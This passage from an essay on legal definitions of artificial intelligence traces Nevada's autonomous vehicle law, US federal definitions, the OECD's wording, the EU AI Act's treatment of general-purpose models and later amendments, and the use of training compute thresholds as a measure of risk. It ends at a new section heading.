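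Calo later told a reporter that Nevada's was the first definition of AI he had seen in a state statute and that "they had to strike it out and rewrite it", a remark that Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!* reproduces. In his Brookings Institution paper, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, he counted the law among the first errors that lawmakers had made about robots through lack of expertise, and wrote that it would have imposed heavy obligations on cars already on sale. Lexus owners probably never faced those obligations, because the department's exclusion took effect together with the detailed duties. The state still had to pass a second statute, which caused it some embarrassment. Lack of expertise seems only part of the explanation, since Calo had published his warning in the month of the hearing.

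Nevada has since moved further from defining AI. The current Nevada Revised Statutes, *Chapter 482A* (2025), define an autonomous vehicle by levels 3 to 5 of SAE J3016, an engineering standard for automated driving, so officials don't have to decide whether a car is intelligent or behaves like a person. A level 3 car drives itself but may need a person to take over, while cars at levels 4 and 5 can come to a safe stop unaided. The department can adopt later versions of the standard by regulation.

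### Scherer's search for a definition

Naming a task works in a law about cars, but not in a single law for AI in general, such as the one Scherer proposed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). His law would create an agency to certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken every care. A great deal of money would therefore depend on what counted as AI.

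Scherer argued that AI is hard to define because of the word "intelligence" rather than "artificial". Humans are the only beings that everyone agrees are intelligent, so people define intelligence by human traits such as self-awareness, language, learning and reasoning, which are themselves hard to define. He quoted McCarthy, who had admitted late in life that nobody had a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to human intelligence.

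One way to define AI was to name tasks that only an intelligent machine could do. Chess was long the favourite, but people stopped treating it as a sign of intelligence after a computer beat the world's best player in 1997. A statute tied to such a task would stop describing AI as soon as a machine succeeded at it.

Another approach was to define AI as machines that work to achieve goals, which Scherer thought was the most common definition among researchers. He objected that this replaces one obscure word with another. In ordinary speech a goal is an intention, and whether a machine can have intentions is a metaphysical question. If a goal is only an objective that can be stated precisely, then even a stamping machine has a goal, which is to stamp.

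Russell and Norvig's textbook offered a third option, systems that act rationally. Scherer thought this definition was both too broad and too narrow for a law. It covers chess programs and computer opponents in video games, which endanger nobody. It also leaves out programs that act irrationally, which may be more dangerous because nobody can predict them.

Scherer openly declined to settle how AI should be defined. He defined it, "in a blissfully circular fashion", as machines capable of tasks that would be said to require intelligence if a human performed them. This is almost word for word Minsky's 1968 definition.

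His article offers the basis for a better answer. After setting the definition aside, he listed features that make AI risky, including that it acts without supervision, that its makers may not foresee what it does, and that people may lose control of it. His example of unforeseen behaviour was C-Path, a learning program that studied breast cancer samples. It found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did, contrary to medical opinion at the time. A legislature could attach duties to features like these, much as Nevada did in 2013 when it considered only whether a person had to control or watch the car. But the features come in degrees, so drafters would still have to set a threshold.

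### Five official definitions

Congress avoided choosing among such options by listing most of them. In December 2017 members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, a bill to create an advisory committee on AI. The lawyer John Frank Weaver quoted its definition in full in *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law* (2018). AI could be any of the following:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience
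- systems that think like humans, "such as cognitive architectures and neural networks"
- systems that act like humans, for example by passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation
- techniques, including machine learning, that approximate some cognitive task
- systems that act rationally

The second, third and last match categories in Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the second, the bill gave cognitive architectures and neural networks as examples of machines that think like people. That pairing would have surprised researchers of the 1970s, because cognitive architectures are models of the whole mind, and the best known descend from Newell's work on symbols.

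Weaver thought a broad definition made sense for a fast-moving subject, partly because it avoided the shifting standard that had disqualified chess. But he expected trouble if the definition were ever used for real regulation, since a good lawyer could argue that a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, fit the first item. The bill addressed this by letting the committee revise the definitions, but it never became law.

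Most of its definition survived in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. The drafters removed the Turing test and a sentence saying that the more human-like a system was, the more it counted as AI. They added to the item on learning that a system improves "when exposed to data sets", which describes how engineers train neural networks. The section required the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI, so an overly wide definition did little harm there. But an executive order of December 2020 then adopted it as the reference point for how civilian agencies should use AI, which is a more demanding purpose.

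An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its own definition in April 2019. It described AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, that people design to pursue a complex goal. Such a system perceives its surroundings through data, interprets and reasons about the data, and decides on the best action. The group added that AI systems "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". Few earlier definitions had so plainly given the two approaches equal standing.

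The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a shorter definition on 22 May 2019. It described an AI system as a machine that serves "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings, whether physical or simulated, and that works with more or less autonomy. It did not mention generated content.

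Congress used the OECD's wording in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and coordinates federal research, but added three steps. An AI system perceives an environment, abstracts what it perceives into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and uses the models to formulate options. The OECD's own experts had described the same steps, but they had also allowed people to build the model manually, an option Congress left out. Read literally, the added steps exclude MYCIN, because people wrote its rules. The Act's drafters probably didn't intend this, since MYCIN easily fits the definition's first sentence, but it reverses the omission of the 1970s, when learning programs did not count.

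| Definition | What its drafters assumed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI bill, 2017 | AI resembles human thought or behaviour, learns, or acts rationally | Hardly anything, so it has no clear outer edge |
| Section 238(g), 2018 | The same, with learning from data sets | Again very little |
| EU expert group, April 2019 | A system pursues a complex goal by choosing the best action | Systems whose product is a text or picture rather than an action |
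| OECD, May 2019 | People set the objectives, and the system predicts, recommends or decides | Generated content, and objectives that nobody set |
| National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | The same, and the system builds its model automatically | The same, and perhaps programs made of hand-written rules |

### Unicorns in the Andes

Programs that generated content already existed when the last three definitions appeared. Christie's had sold its computer-generated portrait in October 2018. On 14 February 2019 the American laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fluent news report that included a named biologist. OpenAI withheld the full model until November because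 it thought the model was too easy to misuse for fake news and spam.

The European experts published their definition less than two months after that announcement, and the OECD adopted its own about three months after it. The OECD's experts can be excused, because they held their last meeting on 8 and 9 February, five days before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-2 was also easy to underrate. It took ten attempts to produce the unicorn story, and Weitzel notes that the best model of its kind in 2019 could not identify the American state with the largest land area.

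Congress had less excuse for omitting generated content from its definition of AI in the National AI Initiative Act. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, seven months before the act became law. In a test by its developers, people trying to tell its short news articles from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. On 23 December 2020 the president signed a separate act that told federal science agencies to support research on fake images and other synthetic content. The National AI Initiative Act became law nine days later.

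It is debatable whether the omission excluded language models. GPT-2 works by prediction, as IBM's trigram model did in the 1970s. It estimates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An official could include GPT-2 by calling each word a prediction. But the finished article about unicorns that a reader sees is not a prediction, recommendation or decision, and OpenAI feared harm from such articles. The untidy 2018 definition covers GPT-2 more clearly, because writing a news report is a task that requires "human-like" communication and because GPT-2 is a neural network.

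The phrase "human-defined objectives" raises a different problem. GPT-2 meets the condition easily enough, since engineers set it the objective of predicting words and a user sets it another by typing a request. A system that picked up an aim in training that nobody had specified would meet it less well. Scherer had written at length about machines that follow their programmed objectives in ways their makers never intended. A machine with an unintended objective would be at least as worrying, but a literal reader could say it fell outside the definition. The OECD dealt with both problems in November 2023, when it added "content" to the list of outputs and accepted implicit objectives.

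The older wording is still in use. Nevada's governor signed another act on AI on 30 May 2025, according to Plural's *AB 325* (2025), and an amended text of the bill again used the phrases "human-defined objectives" and "predictions, recommendations or decisions". The omission of content does little harm there, because the bill forbids a public utility to rely solely on AI for a final decision to cut off service in a disaster, and the definition already covers decisions.

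## 2021–2026: general-purpose models and the EU definition

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it listed "content" first among an AI system's outputs, ahead of predictions, recommendations and decisions. The OECD's definition had omitted content, and the OECD did not change it until more than two years later. A program that wrote news reports would have counted as AI under the Commission's proposal, but such programs did not fit the rest of the Act because the Commission had classified AI systems by purpose.

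### The list of techniques

In the 2021 proposal, an AI system was software that could produce such outputs for objectives that people had set, provided that its developers had used a technique from the list in Annex I. The European Commission put three groups on the list:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, inference engines and symbolic reasoning
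- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

This list covered both sides of nearly every dispute in the field's history, and all four strep programs qualified under it. It included both expert systems and deep learning, and its third group included the methods that Pearl had brought into AI and those that Jelinek's group had used outside it.

The European Commission expected the list to become outdated. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies". The Commission therefore proposed that it could amend the list through delegated acts, which let it change details of a law unless Parliament or the member states object. Staff of the European Parliament summarised the result as "a single future-proof definition of AI".

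Under Article 4, the Commission could add a technique to the list only if it had characteristics similar to those of the techniques already there. A similar rule in 1975 would have excluded neural networks, because a list of AI techniques would probably have contained only symbolic ones. The limit mattered much less in 2021, because the list already covered statistics, search and optimisation, and almost any new program would use at least one of them.

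The list's main problem was that it was too broad. Read literally, "statistical approaches" covers a program that calculates an average. A parliamentary briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, reported that stakeholders and experts wanted the definition revised, and the member states soon began narrowing it.

### Risk by intended purpose

The Commission proposed sorting AI systems into four tiers. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems would have to meet detailed requirements, some others would only have to disclose that they were AI, and the rest would have no new duties. A system could be high-risk because it belonged to a product that already needed an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or because its use fell within one of eight areas listed in another annex, including hiring, credit and policing.

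A system's tier depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The network that reads throat photographs has an obvious intended purpose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any tier because by definition it has no specific purpose.

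Choosing a tier required knowing a system's purpose, and so did meeting the duties for high-risk systems. A provider had to test whether the system performed consistently for its intended purpose. The training data had to be representative of the people on whom customers would use the system, and also "free of errors and complete". For the strep network, a provider can sensibly ask whether the photographs include enough children. Nobody can answer such questions about a model trained on a large part of the web until somebody decides what the model is for, and no collection of web pages is free of errors.

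The Commission could also add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they were at least as dangerous as those already listed. The drafters had prepared for new techniques that resembled the old ones and for new dangers in familiar fields, but neither power helped with a product not tied to a particular field. GPT-3 had been available for almost a year by then, though few people outside the industry had used it.

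### From exemption to separate rules

In August 2021 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University named such models foundation models, defining them as models that are trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Gstrein and colleagues explain the two properties that the Stanford group stressed. Emergence means that the model's behaviour comes out of the training data and not from anything its engineers designed. Homogenisation means that a single generic model serves many applications.

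Earlier learning programs needed a new set of labelled examples and a new model for every task, and even then they could perform poorly on data from a different source. Gstrein and colleagues mention a program that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre and much worse in scans from another. Because each program did one task, a law organised by intended purpose suited them. The Stanford definition focused on the model that many systems share, while the Commission's proposal dealt only with finished systems.

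The member states noticed the problem that autumn while negotiating in the Council of the European Union. After 18 of them sent written comments, the Slovenian presidency drafted the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November. Its new Article 52a treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

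This exclusion was consistent with a law that regulates uses, since a general-purpose system has no set use. A company that turned such a system into a hiring tool would still have had to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring. But that company would not have chosen the training data and might not have had access to the weights, so it would have had duties that only the model's developer could properly fulfil.

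The presidency also rewrote the definition of AI to exclude "more traditional software systems". An AI system now had to infer how to reach its objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling", as well as use a listed technique. The drafters added "generative AI systems" in brackets after "content". A year before ChatGPT, they therefore had one term for programs that write and draw and another for programs without a fixed use, and they chose to exempt the second kind. They had seen these systems clearly enough to name them, so their failure was one of judgment.

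The Council changed its position within a year. Its formal position of 6 December 2022 would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt the requirements. It also dropped the annex of techniques and kept only its first two groups, which it moved into the definition itself. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, far too recently for the Council to have been responding to it.

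ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The legislators seem to have been surprised by the scale of use, since the Council had already written a lot about this type of system.

Parliament went furthest in separating the model from the product. An April 2023 working draft, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), defined a "foundational model" as "an AI system" trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. By June the same definition, which closely follows Stanford's, began with "an AI model". This change moved the legal duty from a product to a component that many products share. The April draft proposed that developers manage risks and test their models thoroughly for unforeseen weaknesses, however the models were developed or distributed. Inside Privacy's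 *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the new duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Its definition of an AI system had no list of techniques and, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* notes, had moved closer to the OECD's. Following the OECD's 2019 wording, it named predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs but omitted content, even though the same text had special rules for generative AI. The omission did not exclude generative systems, because the words "such as" made the list non-exhaustive.

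On 8 November 2023, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to include content as a type of output and to allow for implicit objectives. The new definition also requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", whereas the 2019 version required only that it make them. The OECD also mentioned for the first time that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment.

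EU negotiators adopted nearly all of this a month later. General-purpose models were among their most disputed subjects because France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's approach. The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| Text | Test for an AI system | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Generates outputs, and developers used a listed technique | No rules of their own |
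| Council draft, November 2021 | Infers how to reach human-defined objectives, with a listed technique | Exempt, as they have no intended purpose |
| Council position, December 2022 | Infers, by machine learning or by logic- and knowledge-based approaches | High-risk requirements, in an adapted form |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Generates outputs for explicit or implicit objectives | Duties for developers of foundation models |
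| Final Act, 2024 | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, and further ones for the most capable |

### What counts as a general-purpose model

The final EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models by what they can do. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products.

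Two changes from Parliament's text make this definition more durable. Parliament had required that a foundation model be trained on broad data at scale. The negotiators' *GPAI Compromise proposal* (December 2023) made such training only an example, with the phrase "including when trained with a large amount of data", so a model built in a completely different way would still qualify if it were capable enough. Parliament had also required that a model be "designed for" generality, whereas the final definition includes models that turn out to be general without being designed for it.

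The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is vague. The Act contains 68 definitions, but none of "AI model", and it does not specify how much generality is significant. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* warns that the definition could cover a wide variety of technologies and may end up before the EU's Court of Justice. As a rough guide, the preamble suggests that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (weights, in a neural network) and has learned from a large amount of data by predicting parts of it. By that measure, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, would have qualified in 2019.

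Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training compute, its developer must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Act measures high impact against "the most advanced" models, so the standard rises as models improve. A model that was among the most capable in 2024 may fall well short of the standard a few years later while remaining just as dangerous.

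### The definition of an AI system, element by element

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published draft guidance on it that month and adopted the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission divides the definition into seven elements.

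| Element | The Commission's reading | What the element excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers and living tissue that computes | Almost nothing |
| Designed for "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning while in use is optional | Nothing |
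| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode, or that an observer can deduce from behaviour | Almost nothing |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Developers used machine learning or a logic- and knowledge-based approach | Most ordinary software |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Each involves a different degree of human involvement | Very little |
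| Outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on a robot arm or a flow of data is enough | Very little |

The autonomy requirement is weaker than it sounds. In the Commission's view, a system that works from manually entered data is independent enough if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Arguably, a pocket calculator meets this test. The Commission also says that autonomy concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, not the technique behind it.

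Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so a network with frozen weights qualifies just as one that keeps learning does. The French Constitutional Council treated that difference as decisive for public authorities in 2018, but it does not affect whether the AI Act applies.

The element about objectives covers aims that nobody set, which the OECD's 2019 text had left out. The Commission says implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The high-risk tier depends on the intended purpose, so an aim that a system acquires by accident helps to bring it under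 the definition but does not move it into a higher tier.

The definition therefore relies almost entirely on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. In everyday use, a program infers while it runs, as MYCIN did when it diagnosed patients from their symptoms. The Commission reads the Act more broadly, taking "infers how" to refer mainly to the way developers build a system. Recital 12 of the preamble lists two kinds of technique that make inference possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These were the first two groups on the 2021 list, which the negotiators removed from the definition. The Commission now uses most of that list to explain the definition.

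### Logistic regression and the age of a method

The Commission, however, excludes some methods in the third group on the 2021 list, statistics and optimisation. It puts four kinds of program outside the law, even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner": systems that improve mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good enough answers), and simple predictions such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The first kind includes "linear or logistic regression methods", which the Commission says do not go beyond basic data processing. It adds that many years of use may be a sign of this.

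Centor's group applied logistic regression to sore throats in 1981, and lenders have long used it for credit scores. The Commission's 2021 list would clearly have included it, as a statistical approach if not as machine learning.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, objected the day after the draft appeared. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argued that the passage on regression applies only to systems for improving optimisation. The Commission distinguishes between making a calculation run better and adjusting the model that makes decisions. An official who uses regression to decide who is eligible for a welfare benefit is doing the second, so the law still covers the system.

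ICCL also accused the Commission of contradicting recital 12. According to the recital, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of these is enough. Logistic regression learns its weights from data. The Commission accepts that such methods can infer, but still treats them as basic data processing. ICCL called the Commission's reliance on the methods' age "bizarre", since how long a method has been in use does not show whether it infers.

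ICCL seems right about the text. The legislators wrote nothing about the age of a method, and a regression fitted to past cases derives a model from data, which the recital treats as a mark of AI. The Commission left the disputed passages in the final guidelines it adopted, but a careful company would not want to rely on those passages, because a court could take ICCL's view.

The test of age could also eventually exclude neural networks. Banks have used them to read cheques since 1996, which will surely count as many years one day. The Commission has come close to adopting a version of the AI effect, in which a technique is no longer considered AI once it becomes familiar. This habit is amusing in a research field, but a borrower whom a bank wrongly refuses is harmed as much by an old formula as by a new one.

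The Commission also excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Taken literally, this would exempt a neural network that predicted no better than an average. Schuett's example of a self-driving car that cannot spot pedestrians raised the same problem, since the worst products would have no legal duties.

The Commission sensibly wanted to spare small firms from hiring a lawyer to find out whether a spreadsheet counts as AI, but the Act's risk tiers already protect them. According to the Commission, the Act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems, so firms lose little if a harmless program is classified as AI. Excluding a method from the definition therefore matters mainly for systems with serious uses.

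### MYCIN under the AI Act

Expert systems were the standard example of AI in the 1980s. Whether the EU AI Act covers them depends on a phrase in recital 12, under which AI systems should not include those that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People wrote all of the roughly 500 rules in MYCIN, an expert system that textbooks once presented as the model of AI, so the phrase, read on its own, seems to exclude it.

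But the same recital also supports counting MYCIN as AI, because it accepts systems that "infer from encoded knowledge". MYCIN's developers wrote the rules, but the inference engine selected which rules to chain together for each patient, and nobody had written out those chains. The Commission takes this view and lists expert systems among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. One of its examples closely resembles MYCIN: an early medical expert system that draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using doctors' encoded knowledge.

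| Program | Probable result under the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | AI, because it reasons from encoded knowledge |
| A program that adds up the four strep points | Probably basic data processing |
| The same points, fitted to records by logistic regression | Disputed: possibly outside, but AI in ICCL's view |
| The network that reads throat photographs | AI, because it learned from data |
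| A chess program that searches ahead with hand-written scoring rules | Outside, as a classical heuristic |
| A chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model | AI, with separate duties for the model's developer |

The Commission excludes the chess program because it applies predefined rules instead of learning from data, but the same is true of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the kind the Commission includes. The Commission's description of knowledge-based approaches also mentions "searching", which is what the chess program does. For decades researchers treated such programs as central to AI. The Commission also refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical ones it includes.

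The two strep scores are even harder to classify, because they can use the same arithmetic. If "infers" refers to how developers built the system, only the score fitted to data could have learned anything, so the law might treat two identical programs differently.

If a company sold MYCIN in the EU today, the Act would probably classify it as high-risk, because software that diagnoses infections is normally a medical device that needs an outside check. MYCIN had no training data, so the Act's data rules, including the requirement that data be representative, would apply only to the data used to test it. The drafters plainly had programs of this kind in mind, although expert systems were no longer the typical case of AI in the EU.

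### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the Act for the first time in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules its most consequential change. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for uses such as hiring and credit will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and slow national authorities, and did not mention problems with the definitions.

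The Digital Omnibus on AI kept the AI Act's 2024 definitions of "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and "intended purpose", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The only existing definition it changed was "safety component", which can make a product's AI high-risk. Legislators thought this definition was too broad, so it no longer covers parts that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger someone.

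Because of the delay, the parts of the Act have taken effect in nearly the reverse of the order in which they were drafted. The rules for general-purpose models, which Parliament added two years into the process, have applied since 2 August 2025. As of December 2026, the rules for high-risk systems, which were central to the 2021 proposal, are still a year from applying.

The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended for this purpose, or if its design, training or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The provider of a general-purpose image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying it never intended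 this use. The legislators had found that a rule based on purpose alone would miss the systems they were worried about, so they added one based on what a system can do.

A list of techniques also returned, in a place where gaps matter less. A new Annex XIV has codes that the organisations checking high-risk products use to state which types of AI they are competent to assess. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and search, five cover machine learning, mostly divided by type of data, and one covers generative AI. The last code is for "emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes", and its example is agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

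The 2021 annex had no such final category. The Commission can also change the new list "in light of technical progress", and additions need not resemble existing entries. The codes classify the chess program's search method as a type of AI, regardless of how the guidelines treat the program itself.

### Did the law adapt?

Defenders of the Act can cite its chapter on models as proof that a law can keep up with technology. Gstrein and colleagues argue that the chapter marks a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, because developers must examine and document a model before anyone knows how customers will use it. They also suggest that legislators may have settled on the wording because it is flexible, and concede that it will need more interpretation.

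Within three years, EU drafters went from having no rules for general-purpose models, to exempting them outright, to adopting a definition that does not depend on how a model is trained. By comparison, Nevada took two years to replace a single faulty definition. The Omnibus also moved quickly, becoming law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

The EU could adapt the AI Act to general-purpose models largely because of timing. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission's proposal and 20 months before the Act entered into force, so the drafters could add a chapter on these models while the bill was still being negotiated. If they had finished in the autumn of 2022, the Commission could have amended only the lists of techniques and high-risk uses. Adding a technique would not have helped because deep learning was already listed, and adding a high-risk use would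 not have helped because a general-purpose model does not belong to one area of use. Creating duties for the models themselves would have required a new act.

The chapter also left the old tiers in place for products, where general-purpose systems still fit badly. An employer might, for example, use an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, but the chatbot's maker never offered it for that purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system in this way can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The employer would then have to document and test a system that it did not build and cannot inspect. The Omnibus specifies the help that the original maker must give, including technical documents and access for testing. A maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

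## 2023–2026: training compute as a measure of risk

The EU's drafters wanted the heaviest duties to fall only on the most capable general-purpose models, and they needed a way to identify those models before they harmed anyone. The White House faced the same problem in 2023 while writing an executive order on AI, and both chose training compute as the measure.

Once developers have booked the chips, they can estimate how many operations a model will take before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against invoices for the chips and electricity. A model's capabilities can only be tested once it exists, and the results depend on how skilfully the tester prompts it. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that such advantages make compute the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny.

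Compute had also tracked ability well. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve as they increased its weights, training text and computation. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23, and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25 by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Compute rose about a hundredfold each time, and each model could do things its predecessor could not.

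### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the network's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each training token. To predict a token, the network multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. Backpropagation takes four more, two to pass the error signal back through the weight and two to work out how much to change it.

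For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over, at 1.02 × 10^25. The formula is accurate enough for this purpose. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23.

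The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a looser legal standard for counting training compute. Developers may use any method, including adding up the hours their chips ran, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25.

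### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, safety tests and security | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
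| EU guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | In use, but not binding |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | Public safety information and incident reports, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

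The American executive order's general threshold of 10^26 operations was above every model known in 2023, so it initially required almost nothing. The EU's threshold was ten times lower and already covered GPT-4. The American threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, because a model that designs proteins can be small and still dangerous. The order therefore already treated the same number of operations as posing different risks depending on the training data.

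Governor Gavin Newsom of California made the same point in September 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that also used the 10^26 threshold. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. SB 53 requires less of developers, mostly disclosure, so a badly chosen threshold does less harm. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the act in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, includes a finding that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risk and need new legislation.

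According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. The EU and the American states still use different training-compute thresholds. In October, Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) gave 10^25 operations for the EU and 10^26 for California and New York.

The EU guidelines use the lower threshold of 10^23 to decide which models are general-purpose. The Commission wanted a figure that small developers could check easily, since nobody could list every task that makes a model general. It settled on roughly what developers spend when they train a billion-parameter model on a great deal of data. By the formula, that model would be trained on about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-2 had enough parameters but was trained on far less text, so it would fall well below the threshold, while GPT-3 would be above it.

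The criterion is only indicative. A speech transcription program trained with 10^24 operations meets it because it generates text, but the Commission would not call the program general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

### Better algorithms

The thresholds were based on the assumption that a given amount of compute produces a fairly stable level of ability, but better training methods keep raising that level. DeepMind showed this in 2022, before any of these laws existed. Its Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took a similar amount of compute for both, an estimated 5 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on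 a broad test of school and professional subjects and Gopher scored 60%.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model trained at the end of 2026 would need only about 4 × 10^23 operations to match one trained with 10^25 at the end of 2023. The newer model would fall far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk despite performing as well.

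The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU threshold, a thirtieth of the American one and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. On many published tests V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, so a compute threshold can miss a model as capable as those it was meant to cover. DeepSeek estimated that the chips for the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff.

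### Training on another model's answers

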